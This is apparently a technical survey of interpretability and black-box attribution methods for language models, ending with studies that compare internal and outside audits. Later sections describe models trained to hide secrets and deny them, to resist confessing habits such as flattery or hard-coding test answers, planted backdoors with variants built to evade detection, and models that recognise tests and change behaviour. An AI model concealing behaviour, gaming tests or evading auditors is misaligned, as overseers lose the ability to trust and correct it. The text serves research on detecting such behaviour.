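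The logit lens can be expected to fail without skip connections, because the earlier layers need not use the same coordinates as the output matrix. In a residual model, we can rotate the coordinates without changing the output only if we use the same rotation at every layer, but a skip-free model allows a different rotation after each layer. The lens also no longer shows what the model would output if the later blocks wrote nothing, because in a skip-free model the output matrix would then receive a vector of zeros. Direct logit attribution would attribute everything to the last feed-forward part, because no other part writes to the final vector.

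Testing these predictions on a language model was impractical until recently. *Deep Transformers without Shortcuts* (2023) found that a standard 36-block transformer could not learn without skip connections unless the researchers modified its attention. *Cutting the Skip* (Ji, Martens and colleagues, 2025) addressed the problem through the choice of initial weights. *The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers* (Ji, Sabanayagam and colleagues, 2026) reported skip-free language models of up to 24 layers, with a small loss in performance. No one appears to have published a lens test on such a model.

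The least-squares account of the Jacobian lens assumes Gaussian vectors, and the 2026 skip-free models may satisfy that assumption better than ordinary transformers, even though there is less reason to expect the logit lens to work on them. Their internal values stayed close to a Gaussian distribution, while those of comparable residual models developed extreme outliers. In a simplified analysis, mixing $d$ coordinates through a dense matrix divides the excess kurtosis, a measure of how heavy a distribution's tails are, by about $d$. A skip connection prevents this because it passes each coordinate on unmixed. However, the measurements concern individual values, and the least-squares account requires the whole vector to be Gaussian.

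### Side channels

Some models keep the running sum but add routes that bypass it. In attention, each head copies value vectors, which it computes from the stream at earlier positions. A model with value residuals also gives later layers the value vectors of the first layer, for example by using

$$\tilde V_l = V_l + \lambda V_1$$

in place of $V_l$. *Value Residual Learning* (2024) tested such connections in an 8-layer transformer. Those from the first layer improved its predictions, while those from the second gave no significant benefit. Extra connections to the original embedding helped less than connections to the first layer's values. The embedding is already part of the stream, but the paper suggests that later additions may dilute it.

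Per-layer embeddings have a similar effect. Gemma 3n, a Google model for phones and laptops, looks up an additional vector for the current token at every layer. Later layers therefore have direct access to the token's identity, even if the residual stream no longer represents it.

In both designs, the final vector is still a sum. The side channels affect what a block writes, but the block still adds its output to the stream, so direct logit attribution works as before. However, the stream at a middle layer no longer contains all the information about that position that later layers can use. For example, if a researcher replaces the stream vector for "France" with the one for "Japan" at layer 10 of a model with value residuals, later heads still receive the first layer's values for "France". With $\lambda = 1$ and values of similar size, the patch changes only about half of what those heads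 copy. If the model's answer stays the same, the researcher might wrongly conclude that the country's identity is not represented at layer 10. Lenses also miss what the side channels carry, because even the Jacobian lens follows only the effects that pass through the stream vector it reads.

Huginn's repeated input is also a side channel, and the replacement test shows how completely such a channel can override the stream. Researchers would have to patch the side channel and the stream together to measure a position's total contribution. Patching each separately would show which one the later layers rely on.

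## Explaining a model from inputs and outputs alone

Black-box methods change a model's input and record how the output changes. They work the same way on GPT-2, Mamba and Kimi K3, because the output includes the effects of every stream, recurrent state and side channel. But they don't directly show the steps between input and output.

### Levels of access

The choice of method depends on what the model's owner makes available.

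| Access | What a researcher can measure | Structural assumptions dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | How often the model gives a certain answer | All |
| Text with token probabilities | How likely a given response is | All |
| Internal vectors, forward passes only | The effect of changing or removing a component | Differentiability, and others depending on the method |

A researcher who uses only a model's text, or its text and token probabilities, doesn't need to assume additivity, shared coordinates, harmless normalisation, representative direct effects, a single stream or differentiability. A researcher who uses internal vectors but not gradients can drop only the differentiability assumption. The logit lens, for example, needs no gradients but still relies on shared coordinates.

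Token probabilities mainly add precision. Suppose that deleting a sentence from a prompt lowers the chance of a correct one-word answer from 90% to 85%. Token probabilities show this drop with one query per version of the prompt. With text only, estimating the drop from 100 samples per version gives a standard error of 4.7 percentage points, almost as large as the drop itself. For long responses, sampling can't estimate the probability of the exact wording because the same paragraph almost never recurs, so the researcher has to measure something coarser, such as whether the final answer is correct.

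### Deleting one piece at a time

The simplest method is leave-one-out deletion. The researcher divides the prompt into $n$ pieces, such as words or sentences, deletes one piece at a time, and measures the change in the output. Write $f(S)$ for the output when only the pieces in the set $S$ remain, and $N$ for the set of all pieces. The score of piece $i$ is

$$f(N) - f(N \setminus \{i\}),$$

and scoring every piece takes $n + 1$ queries.

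Suppose a prompt asks where Ana lives and contains two clues, "Ana lives in Paris" and "Ana's home is in the French capital". The model answers "Paris" if it has at least one clue. Deleting either clue alone doesn't change the answer, so leave-one-out gives both a score of 0, although the model could not answer if both were deleted. Self-repair causes the same problem when researchers ablate components one by one.

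### LIME

LIME, a method from 2016, deletes several pieces at once and fits a simple model to the results:

1. Make many copies of the input with random pieces missing.
2. Record the model's output on each copy.
3. Give each copy a weight $\pi(S)$ that is larger the closer the copy is to the original.
4. Choose a constant $b$ and one coefficient $w_i$ per piece to minimise

$$\sum_S \pi(S)\Big(f(S) - b - \sum_{i \in S} w_i\Big)^2,$$

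usually with a penalty on large coefficients.

The coefficients are the scores. The fitted formula is a surrogate, meaning a simple approximation of the model near this one input. For numerical inputs, the method adds random noise instead of deleting pieces.

The prompt about Ana has four possible copies. If all four have equal weight and the fit has no penalty, each clue gets a coefficient of 0.5. If each missing clue reduces a copy's weight tenfold, the coefficients drop to 0.09, because the copy with neither clue hardly affects the fit. LIME's scores therefore depend on how the researcher defines closeness, and they approach the leave-one-out scores as that definition narrows.

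### Shapley values

Shapley values avoid this choice. Imagine adding the pieces to an empty prompt one by one. A piece's Shapley value is the change in the output when it arrives, averaged over all possible orders:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\big].$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the pieces in $S$ come before $i$. In the example, whichever clue comes first changes the output from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing. Each clue comes first in half of the orders, so each gets a value of one half. The values always add up to $f(N) - f(\emptyset)$, which is 1 here. Integrated gradients also has this property, called completeness.

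An exact calculation needs the output for every subset, which means about a million queries for 20 pieces and about $3 \times 10^{29}$ for 98. KernelSHAP, part of the widely used SHAP software, estimates the values by regression. It fits the same kind of linear formula as LIME, but with the weights

$$\pi(S) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}$$

and the requirement that the formula match the model exactly on the full input and the empty one. With all subsets included, the coefficients equal the Shapley values. In practice, researchers sample the subsets.

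A missing piece of the input also needs a replacement. For tables of numbers, KernelSHAP fills the gaps with values from other examples and averages the results. The KernelSHAP experiments in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) used 500 subsets and 100 replacement examples, so one explanation could require up to 50,000 altered inputs.

### Tracing a response to its context

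*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) adapted the regression approach to long prompts. The method identifies which sentences of a supplied text caused a language model to write a particular statement. These sentences need not support the statement. If the model wrote it because it misread a sentence, the method should identify that sentence.

The method randomly deletes half of the sentences on average, feeds the model the shortened text followed by the original response, and records the probability $p$ that the model assigns to that response. After repeating this many times, it fits a linear formula to $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which, unlike a probability, has no upper or lower limit. The fit uses LASSO, a form of regression whose penalty sets many coefficients to exactly zero. The method needs the probability of text that the researcher supplies, so it doesn't work with a service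 that reports probabilities only for newly generated tokens.

The penalty keeps the number of queries low, because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example with 98 sentences, 32 altered prompts were enough for an accurate fit, about a third of what leave-one-out would take. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on summaries and on answers to questions about one or several documents, using Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. They deleted the highest-scoring sentences and measured how far the response's probability fell. With 32 queries, ContextCite did at least as well as leave-one-out and as methods that score sentences by attention, gradients or similarity of meaning. Attention scores came close on Llama but did poorly on Phi.

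They also hid instructions in the text meant to hijack the response. When the attack worked, ContextCite ranked the hidden instruction as the most influential source more than 95% of the time.

### Combinations of words

A single score per piece can't show how pieces work together. Suppose one sentence in Ana's prompt instead gave her street and another gave that street's city, so that the model needed both. Each sentence would have a Shapley value of one half, the same as when either clue suffices.

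Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, discuss the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score words separately give "never" and "fails" positive scores, although the positive meaning comes from the combination. SPEX therefore also gives a coefficient to each important set of words $T$:

$$F(T) = \operatorname{mean}_{S}\big[\chi_T(S)\,f(S)\big].$$

The mean runs over all $2^n$ subsets of the pieces, and the sign $\chi_T(S)$ is +1 if $S$ contains an even number of the pieces in $T$ and −1 otherwise. These coefficients form a Fourier transform for functions of on/off inputs, which the table applies to three idealised cases with two pieces. In the double negative, deleting one word reverses the sentiment and deleting both restores it.

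| How the output depends on the pieces | Leave-one-out | Shapley values | Coefficient of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either suffices | 0 and 0 | ½ and ½ | −¼ |
| Both are necessary | 1 and 1 | ½ and ½ | +¼ |
| Double negative | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 | +½ |

Leave-one-out misses the redundant clues, Shapley values miss the double negative, and the pair's coefficient distinguishes all three cases.

A 100-word input has $2^{100}$ coefficients, so SPEX assumes that only a few are large and that these each involve only a few words. It deletes words in patterns that make the coefficients add up in a limited number of groups. If a group contains only one large coefficient, further patterns flip its sign in a sequence that identifies the words involved. The patterns come from an error-correcting code, which engineers use to recover messages from noisy signals.

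Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on film reviews and on two question-answering datasets. They measured how well each surrogate predicted the model's output on 10,000 new random deletions, using $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the average. On long inputs, SPEX did up to 20% better than methods that score pieces separately. It can handle about 1,000 pieces, whereas earlier methods that account for combinations could handle only about 20. But it needs about 20,000 queries for an input with 100 pieces.

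*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduced the number of queries about tenfold by using the fact that important combinations usually contain smaller important ones. When one piece was removed from one of the strongest combinations, the remaining set was also among the strongest more than 80% of the time. Boosted decision trees, which add up many small trees, learn such patterns from little data, so ProxySPEX fits them to the model's outputs and then calculates the coefficients from them. With about $2n\log_2 n$ to $8n\log_2 n$ queries for $n$ pieces, or 1,300 to 5,300 for 100 pieces, its surrogates were roughly 15–25% more faithful than LASSO's.

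The trees are less suited to finding combinations whose smaller parts aren't important on their own. In the idealised double negative, for example, both single-word coefficients are zero, so a tree that tests one word at a time gains nothing by splitting on either. Butler and colleagues confirmed in simulations that the method does worse on such functions.

They also cite results in which SHAP scores had an $R^2$ below zero on inputs of this size, worse than always predicting the average. Even exact Shapley values can have a negative $R^2$, so these results don't imply that the software estimated them badly. Suppose an input has three clues and any one is enough for an output of 1. Each clue's exact Shapley value is 1/3, so the predicted output when one clue remains is 1/3, but the true output is 1. Over all eight subsets of the clues, the Shapley values have an $R^2$ of −0.9, while an ordinary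 linear fit reaches 0.43. Shapley values divide up the total change in output, so a researcher who wants to predict the effects of deletions should fit a surrogate to predict them.

In a case study, Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini an altered version of the trolley problem. The trolley was moving away from the five people on the track, so there was no reason to pull the lever, but the model answered incorrectly 92.1% of the time. Using SPEX, they found that the two occurrences of "trolley" together with "pulling" and "lever" pushed the model towards the wrong answer. They suggest that the model may be overfitted to the original puzzle. The result fits that explanation, but SPEX identifies only which words matter, not what the model does with them.

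On questions that require several documents, the combinations SPEX found also overlapped with the sentences people had marked as necessary. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) questions this comparison because the annotators marked pieces of text without indicating how they combine. It considers SPEX highly transferable between models but notes that researchers have tested it on only a few datasets.

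### Restarting a chain of thought

When a model reasons in writing, its own earlier sentences become part of its input. Deleting one of them and keeping the rest would leave later sentences that the model may have written only because of it. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, instead restart the reasoning from a chosen sentence:

1. Cut the text just before the sentence, and let the model finish the reasoning 100 times.
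2. Cut it just after the sentence, and do the same.
3. From the continuations in step 1, keep those whose first new sentence differs in meaning from the original.
4. Compare the final answers in the two groups by KL divergence, which gives the sentence's importance.

To use resampling, researchers need only the text, but they must be able to see the reasoning and restart it partway through. Resampling captures how the answer changes when the model writes something else, which a gradient on a finished transcript does not. In the earlier example where a model always succeeds after writing "multiply" and never after "add", researchers would find by resampling that the choice of word determines the answer.

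Bogdan and colleagues applied the method to a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model and ten difficult mathematics problems, with one correct and one incorrect solution for each. The solutions had 144 sentences on average, so resampling every sentence of one solution 100 times takes about 14,400 continuations. Sentences that set out a plan, expressed doubt or reconsidered an earlier step had the most influence on the answer. Calculations had less influence, although they made up about a third of all sentences.

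An older test stops the model after each sentence and forces it to answer immediately. Calculations matter most by that measure. Its results differ from those of resampling because a calculation can supply the answer even when an earlier plan had already made that answer inevitable. In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It was heading toward an answer of 20, counting four digits for each 6, until it proposed in its 13th sentence to convert the number to decimal first, which led to the correct answer, 19. Accuracy rose sharply at that sentence under resampling but not with forced answers, because the model had not yet done the conversion.

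Step 3 can leave few continuations to compare. If the model writes an equivalent sentence 90% of the time, only about 10 of the 100 remain, and an accuracy near 50% then has a standard error of 16 percentage points. The two-clue problem also affects this method. If the model would detect an error at either of two sentences, replacing one of them changes little. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis doesn't fully handle such independent sufficient causes.

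### Ablating random sets of components

The regression approach also works on a model's parts. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, introduced COAR, which treats components as the pieces that can be present or absent:

1. Pick a random set of components, such as 2.5% of the total.
2. Set their weights to zero and run the example through the model.
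3. Record the correct answer's logit minus the highest other logit.
4. Repeat many times, and fit a linear formula with one coefficient per component.

If $C'$ is the ablated set, the formula is

$$f(C') \approx b + \sum_{i \notin C'} w_i.$$

This looks like direct logit attribution, but each term is the effect of removing a component, including all its indirect effects. It needs no gradients and no running sum, so in principle it also applies to post-norm models, models with several streams, and models with expert routers. It assumes that the effects of ablations roughly add up, which a researcher can check by predicting the results of new random ablations.

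| Model | Components | Ablations per example | Correlation between predicted and actual outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, short stories | 64,512 | 200,000 | 0.83–0.89 |
| Phi-2, yes-or-no questions | 55,552 | 100,000 | 0.58–0.66 |
| ResNet-50, images | 22,720 | 100,000 | 0.65 |

The ranges for the language models cover tests that ablated 1% to 5% of the components. On ResNet-50, adding up leave-one-out effects gave a correlation of only 0.34, and methods based on integrated gradients also did poorly. But COAR takes a lot of compute. For GPT-2, leave-one-out would take about 64,500 forward passes, while attribution patching would take only a few. In two of the image classifiers, using one fifth of the ablations reduced accuracy only slightly.

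COAR removes many components at once, so it sometimes removes both a component and its backup, but this is rare when the removed sets are small. Suppose two components can each do the same job alone, and every component has a 2.5% chance of being absent. Removing one matters only when the other is also absent, so the linear fit gives each a coefficient of 0.025, compared with 0.5 if half of all components were absent. Removing half of a network would usually destroy its performance, so the linear fit does not solve self-repair in general.

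Butler and colleagues applied ProxySPEX, which gives coefficients for combinations of inputs as well as individual ones, to attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B. On a history test, removing the heads it selected reduced accuracy less than removing those LASSO selected. Combinations accounted for more of the effect in deeper layers, especially combinations of heads in the same layer. Heads in the same layer run in parallel and can't respond to each other's removal, so redundancy is a more likely explanation than backup heads that switch on when others are removed.

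### What these methods still assume

Any method that deletes part of the input has to leave something in its place, even if only a gap. ContextCite removes the text, while SPEX describes replacing it with a mask token. Most chat models, unlike BERT-type models, were not trained with such tokens. Deletion can also change what the remaining text means. If a prompt contains "The meeting was on Monday" and "It moved to Tuesday", removing the first sentence leaves "It" without a referent.

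The altered inputs may be unlike anything the model learned to handle, so its response may reveal little about how it treats normal text. Zero ablation has the same problem inside the model because it pushes internal values out of their usual range. As Shah and colleagues stress, COAR therefore predicts the effect of that shift, not of truly removing a component.

A surrogate must also be simple enough to read and accurate enough to trust. In the two-clue example, the best linear fit has an $R^2$ of 0.67 and predicts 0.25 when both clues are missing, although the true output is 0. Accuracy can fall further when deletions differ from those used for the fit. In a small image classifier, COAR's correlation fell from 0.74 to 0.68 when the share of ablated components rose from the 10% used for fitting to 15%.

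Finally, the outputs must be stable. Random sampling adds noise, which more queries can reduce. But if a provider updates the model between queries, the surrogate describes a mixture of two models, and more queries won't correct that.

### An impossibility result

Bilodeau and colleagues (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2024) prove a more basic limit on any attribution method that has both completeness, measured from the model's average output on a baseline, and linearity. Linearity means that if a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function. Shapley values, as SHAP computes them, and integrated gradients have both properties.

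Suppose a model has one numerical input $x$, and we want to know whether raising $x$ slightly above 1 would raise the output. Model A computes $f(x) = x$. Model B's output rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 2 at $x = 0.5$, then falls to 1 at $x = 1$ and keeps falling. With a baseline of 0, completeness requires the score for $x$ at $x = 1$ to be $f(1) - f(0) = 1$ in both models. But raising $x$ slightly above 1 increases model A's output and decreases model B's.

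The theorem generalises this example. For any behaviour near the input and any score, there is a model with both, because one can adjust the model's behaviour far from the input until the score comes out right. Suppose someone uses only the scores to decide between two possible local behaviours. Then

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity},$$

where sensitivity is the worst-case chance of detecting one behaviour when it is present, and specificity is the worst-case chance of correctly ruling it out. Guessing at random achieves equality. The proof requires that the class of possible models be rich enough to include suitable piecewise linear functions, as neural networks are, and that the baseline include values outside the neighbourhood of interest.

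A worst case might never occur in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They tested whether the scores showed which direction to change a feature in, and whether the output was sensitive to that feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tables, but no method did well on images.

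### Replies to the result

The theorem concerns small changes to a feature, and its proof assumes continuous inputs. Researchers who explain a prompt usually ask what would happen if a sentence were missing, which makes each sentence an on/off feature that the theorem doesn't directly cover. But on/off features have similar problems. For example, redundant clues and jointly necessary clues get identical Shapley values. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) proves that for any number of features, there are on/off functions whose Shapley values mislead about which features are relevant to a prediction.

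Some researchers have responded by changing the scores. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) proposes a new definition that avoids all the known misleading cases of the on/off kind. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that individual scores can't represent some very simple functions when features are correlated, and gives scores to groups of features instead. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, recommend replacing Shapley values altogether with symbolic methods, which derive explanations by logic. These methods generally need a formal description of the model, which someone with access only to inputs and outputs doesn't have.

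Another response is to choose a baseline that matches the question. *On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) considers a baseline that differs from the input in just enough features to change the decision, so that restoring any one of them would bring back the original decision. Features that are the same in both get a Shapley value of zero, and those that differ share the credit equally. The features with nonzero scores are therefore exactly those changed to reverse the decision, though a different baseline could give a different set.

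*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues that no ranking of features, even one based on a new score, can be faithful, stable and complete at once when features are strongly correlated. In its simulations, the order of two features with equal effects flipped about half the time.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that one can test whether a model is sensitive to a feature by repeatedly varying the feature and looking for a change in the output. *Sum-of-Parts* overlooks this when it says that they offer only negative results. Suppose a model has 10 features and its output changes no faster than its input. If a 5% change in the features changes the output by more than 1%, about 20,000 queries will detect this over 90% of the time, with no false alarms. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features.

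ContextCite and COAR partly follow this advice by testing how well their scores predict the effects of new deletions or ablations. Their scores also need not be complete. With three redundant clues, for example, an unpenalised linear fit gives each a coefficient of one quarter, so the coefficients add up to three quarters rather than the total change of 1. The theorem therefore doesn't cover these methods, but their scores are only as good as their predictions for the kind of change the researcher cares about.

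### Steps that leave no trace

A black-box method cannot reveal an internal step if a model without that step would give the same outputs on the inputs tested. Suppose one model answers "How many legs does the animal that spins webs have?" by first identifying a spider, while another has memorised the answer. If both give the same probabilities for the prompt and for every altered version, every method that uses only those outputs will give them the same scores. A related question, such as what the animal eats, might distinguish them. But if two models give the same output for every possible input, no number of queries can show that they compute it differently.

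Other steps affect the output only on rare inputs. A model might check every prompt for a secret phrase and behave normally when the phrase is absent. Its outputs will match those of a model without the check until a test includes the phrase, or something close enough to trigger the same response.

Access to components doesn't fully solve this problem if researchers still judge each component by its effect on the output. Shah and colleagues used COAR on an image classifier they had trained to label any picture with a small blue square as an airplane. Ablating 25 components raised accuracy on pictures with the square from 37% to 84% and hardly changed accuracy on other pictures. They found these components using ten pairs of pictures with and without the square, which required knowing the trigger in advance. A component that acts only when the square is present would have a score near zero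 on every other picture.

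## Internal readings and outside tests on the same models

Access to a model's internals could in principle reveal steps that leave no trace in its outputs. To test whether current methods do this, researchers compare internal and black-box methods on the same task and model. The task needs a known answer, so most studies train a model to have a secret or hidden habit, then measure how often an auditor finds it.

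### Models that keep a secret

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three kinds of model to use a fact while denying they knew it. The first gave hints about a secret word such as "gold". The second followed an encoded instruction in its prompt, and the third answered as if it knew the user's gender. A smaller language model acted as the auditor. It saw one exchange and the output of one method, and knew what sort of secret to look for.

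On ordinary questions, the logit lens usually improved the auditor's guesses. So did sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to split a stream vector into a few features that are easier to read. As a control, the researchers took the same readings from the model before its secret training. These didn't help, except that Llama 3.3 70B could already partly decode the instruction. The useful signal therefore came from the secret, not from the extra text in the auditor's prompt.

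The researchers also asked the models for their secrets directly. The auditor succeeded over 90% of the time on the encoded instruction and the user's gender with the best black-box techniques, which have the model continue a text instead of answering a question. The internal methods also helped on these two secrets, but less. Every method largely failed on the secret word. Cywiński and colleagues point out that a model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, so the residual stream may then contain nothing for a lens to find.

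### Hidden habits and an automated auditor

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made the auditor's task harder by not revealing what kind of thing was hidden. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 habits, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half of the models learned the habit from example conversations and half from invented documents describing it. They then trained every model not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method. The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the model and use one extra tool. It then made ten guesses and succeeded if any was correct.

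| What the auditor had | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and a black-box technique, with inputs written by the auditor | 34.5–35.0% |
| Chat and the same techniques, with many inputs written by a second model | 51.6–58.0% |
| Chat and a vector meant to steer the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The logit lens and sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any group of models. Internal tools as a whole helped most on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, raising the average from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by almost four percentage points. Black-box tools also did badly on the hardest group, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training. On that group, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points.

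These figures depend on the auditor as well as the tool. One model wrote code that passed tests by hard-coding the expected answers. Its sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles. In another case, the features pointed to AI regulation, and the auditor identified a bias against it in 8 of 16 runs, compared with 1 of 16 by chat alone. With two of the black-box tools, it did so in 15 of 16.

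The lens also covered only layer 50 of 80, on 50 general prompts, so it could easily miss a behavior that appears only in a particular kind of conversation. Layer 50 may be too early as well, since in the models Lombardo and colleagues measured, the logit lens rarely matched the final prediction before the last fifth of the network.

### When the model's own explanation is enough

A tool that reads a model's internals may seem useful only because nobody asked the model the right question. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues call this the elicitation confounder in *Pando* (2026). To control for it, they trained 720 copies of a small Gemma model to make yes-or-no decisions from ten listed facts, using a hidden rule that depended on one to four of those facts. Some copies were trained to explain their rule correctly, some to give a false explanation, and some were not trained to explain it at all.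 An auditor saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with a tool's output, and then predicted its other decisions.

Write $D$ for the ten decisions, $V$ for the explanation, $W$ for the tool's output, $X$ for a new case and $Y$ for the model's decision on it. The best accuracy that anyone could achieve then satisfies

$$0 \le \mathrm{Acc}^*(D,V,W) - \mathrm{Acc}^*(D,V) \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,I(Y;W \mid D,V,X)}.$$

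$I$ is the information that the tool adds about the decision for someone who already knows the rest. If $I$ is 0.02 nats (a nat is a unit of information), the tool can raise the best possible accuracy by at most 10 percentage points. A tool can thus describe the model correctly and add nothing if the explanation already contained the rule.

When the explanations were correct, asking the model worked at least as well as any internal method. When they were false or missing, gradient methods raised accuracy by 3 to 5 points, and relevance patching helped most. The logit lens, sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues found that gradient scores mostly followed which facts affected the decision, while the other readings mostly reflected which facts were in the prompt and their values.

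### How much the output scores contain

Access to token scores falls between access to text alone and full internal access. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, showed vision-language models an image and asked a yes-or-no question, such as whether it contained a blue cylinder. They trained probes to recover other facts about the image from the residual stream, from tuned lens readings and from the final logits. The table gives results for Qwen3-VL-8B on artificial scenes. The first two columns show accuracy for the object in the question, and the last shows the average error in the number of other objects.

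| What the probe reads | Colour | Size | Error in count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | 12% | 50% | 2.00 |
| Best layer of the stream | 85% | 89% | 0.60 |
| Tuned lens, two tokens at every layer | 62% | 81% | 1.13 |
| Final logits, two tokens | 14% | 56% | 1.78 |
| Final logits, as many numbers as the lens gives | 85% | 81% | 1.27 |
| The same, with only the top 20 visible per query | 45% | 66% | 1.58 |

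With equal amounts of data, the final logits were about as informative as the lens. They were better for the colour of the object in the question and slightly worse for the background. However, the comparison covers only the lens's scores for "yes" and "no", whereas a full lens reading ranks the whole vocabulary.

The result is less surprising because each logit is a linear function of the normalised final vector. Given as many independent logits as the stream has dimensions, one could solve for that vector exactly. Logits can therefore reveal much of what the last layer contains, but not information from earlier layers that later layers erased.

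The probes also needed examples with known answers. Their accuracy levelled off at around 5,000 queries, though 100 were enough to beat chance. The logits contained information about an object's size even when it was irrelevant to the question.

### Finding backdoors in retrained models

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that only a certain trigger activates. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* compares ways to find a backdoor when the auditor doesn't know the trigger but has a copy of the model from before the retraining that added it. The researchers planted five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B, including one that made the model bring up whales after a special string.

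One method subtracts the original weights from the new ones for every matrix that writes to the residual stream. It decomposes the difference into directions, $\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^{\top}$, and decodes the strongest $u_i$ into words with a lens. A second method decodes the average change in the residual stream on ordinary text. The third uses only output scores and lists the words whose logits rose most often on ordinary text. The table shows where the highest-ranked whale-related word falls among 72,558 words, for the original backdoor and for three versions designed to evade detection.

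| Method | Original | Whale words penalised on normal prompts | Neurons reordered | Only reading matrices changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, logit lens | 28 | 17 | 2,032 | 3,007 |
| Weights, Jacobian lens | 43 | 18 | 432 | 2,327 |
| Weights, J++-lens | 1 | 1 | 101 | 261 |
| Stream, logit lens | 131 | 13,983 | 131 | 4 |
| Stream, J++-lens | 2 | 368 | 2 | 1 |
| Output scores | 1 | over 8,000 | 1 | 1 |

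The output comparison found the original backdoor as well as the best internal method did, but failed when training had removed the trace from normal prompts. The weight comparison worked in that case but failed in the other two. In one, a layer's neurons had been reordered, which makes the weights look different everywhere without changing what the model computes. In the other, the matrices that the method compares had not changed.

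The J++-lens averages Jacobians within groups of similar vectors, then weights the groups by how well they reveal known intermediate concepts on separate tasks. Across the five backdoors and their variants with penalised words, it ranked a target word in the top ten of the weight comparison in 11 of 12 settings. To check for false alarms, the researchers trained control models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. For most backdoors, no method ranked the target words high in the control. The exception was a backdoor that made the model comply with harmful requests. In one version, refusal words ranked as high in the control as in the backdoored model, so finding them shows only that the training changed how the model refuses.

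The backdoor examples also made up 20–50% of the training data in every case. They might be a tiny share of the data in a large, mostly legitimate retraining, and the strongest directions could then mostly reflect other changes.

### Unspoken awareness of being tested

Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested and change their behaviour. Developers usually measure this by checking whether the model mentions a test in its written reasoning, but a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, describe a case where two outside measures moved in opposite directions. When the UK AI Security Institute asked after the conversation, Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. The rate at which the model spontaneously mentioned being tested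 fell from 11.0% for Opus 4.5 to 2.3% for Opus 4.6.

To label each prompt, they trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its answer when it classified the prompt as a test, and not to mention tests in its reasoning. They then tried to predict the symbol from earlier internal vectors. The score is the AUC, the chance that a method rates a random response with the symbol above a random one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. The table shows the median AUC across four datasets.

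| Method | Median AUC |
|---|---|
| Jacobian lens, extended word list | 0.717 |
| Best linear probe | 0.661 |
| Activation oracle (a model trained to answer questions about vectors) | 0.632 |
| Jacobian lens, Anthropic's word list | 0.531 |

Even 0.717 overstates the lens's performance, because it comes from the best of 22 lens scores at the best of 11 positions. On one of the four datasets, the lens was near chance. On another, the first word of the prompt alone predicted the symbol with an AUC of 0.973, compared with 0.777 for the lens just before the reasoning began.

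The symbol appeared more often on prompts that the original model had described as test questions, but slightly less often on those it had flagged as possible tests of its intentions. The experiment is therefore better evidence about recognising exam-style questions than about recognising safety tests.

### Judging methods by what they can change

In an earlier benchmark, *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) tested whether internal methods could control a model. They used the logit lens and the tuned lens to decode a stream vector into token scores, raised the score of one chosen word, and mapped the result back into the stream with a pseudoinverse. They edited sparse autoencoder features in the same way, and for probes they moved the vector along the probe's direction. On four models, including GPT-2 Small and Llama 3 8B, the lenses were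 best at simple edits, such as making the model mention a certain topic. But edits often made the text less coherent, and asking for the topic in the prompt worked better.

According to Bhalla and colleagues, AxBench, an independent benchmark of steering methods, gave similar results. In both cases, the researcher already knew what to change. In the later audits, the auditor also has to discover it, which is harder and closer to why researchers want internal access.

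### Planted and natural behaviour

Training a behaviour into a model can make that behaviour unusually easy to read from the model's internals. In an early draft of their study, Cywiński and colleagues trained the models that keep a secret word almost entirely on conversations about the secret. This biased the residual stream vectors towards the secret on any input, which made internal methods look unrealistically good. Mixing in ten times as much unrelated chat corrected this. The large differences between training methods in *AuditBench* raise the same concern, since nobody knows which method best imitates a behaviour that arises by accident.

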